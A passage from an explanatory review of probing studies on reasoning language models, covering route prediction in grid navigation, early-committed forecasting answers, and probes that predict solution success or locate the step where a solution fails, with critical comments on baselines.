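| Next move | 40% | 54% |
| All of the next four moves | 13% | 9% |

Guessing uniformly among four directions would be correct 25% of the time for one move and 0.4% of the time for a sequence of four, so the probe extracted some information. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing a longer route towards representing the immediate choice. The accuracy of another probe, which reconstructed the grid, fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it, which is consistent with this explanation.

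But the grid in the prompt already contains everything needed to work out a good route. A probe of the grid would be a much stronger baseline than guessing, because efficient routes often continue in one direction for several moves. The model also chooses each later move in a new round of reasoning, which limits how well earlier activations can predict it.

The study also found that 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed grids had been accurate. But on an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal, so almost half of all wrong moves would be right on a map with the goal in a random place. The figure of up to 88% on easier grids is more convincing. The researchers didn't change the activations to see whether the route changed, so the study doesn't test whether the model evaluates the routes or acts on them.

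In forecasting, a model's answer also seems largely settled before it starts reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter forecaster answer immediately. On 67% of questions, this answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the standard test set. This shows that the model commits to an answer early, which it can do without planning how to reach it.

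### Predicting success without knowing the steps

A correctness probe has only two possible labels, so its output doesn't show which method the model is using. If one solution uses algebra and another uses trial and error, and each has a 70% chance of success, a perfect probe gives both the same output. A next-milestone probe in Crafter provides more detail because it predicts a specific event on the way to later rewards.

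Predicting failure doesn't reveal which step caused it either. Subhnil and colleagues had their models continue incorrect solutions from many points along the way to see where success became unlikely. If $V_t$ is the success rate from step $t$, the best rate still to come in that solution is

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

They defined the failing step as the first where $V_t^*$ falls to 0.1 or below. Some solutions have no such step because they were still recoverable at the end, while others were hopeless from the start.

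The ordinary correctness probe was poor at recognising solutions that a particular step had ruined. For the larger model, it gave 81% of them at least a 50% chance of being correct, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions that could still have been saved. Another probe used the same hidden states but different labels and a different training design, and it ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order. A low score from one probe is therefore weak evidence of which kind of failure occurred.

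Subhnil and colleagues also trained probes to find the failing step itself. They compared these with a rule that always picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through the solution, since failing steps tend to come late. For the smaller model, the probe didn't beat this rule in any of ten training runs, even though it had access to the completed solution. An average of five probes beat the rule, but only under one of two training settings. For the larger model, they tested one kind of probe, which did worse than the rule in all five runs.

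The hidden states might still contain information that the probes missed. Subhnil and colleagues think the main limit on the probes is noisy labels, because they estimated each success rate from only 4 to 16 continuations. In many solutions they also read a step's hidden state too early. When they searched for the failing step using the stored success rates instead of a probe, they came within two steps of it in 80.4% of cases. But the same success rates had defined the failing steps, which gave this search an advantage over the probes.
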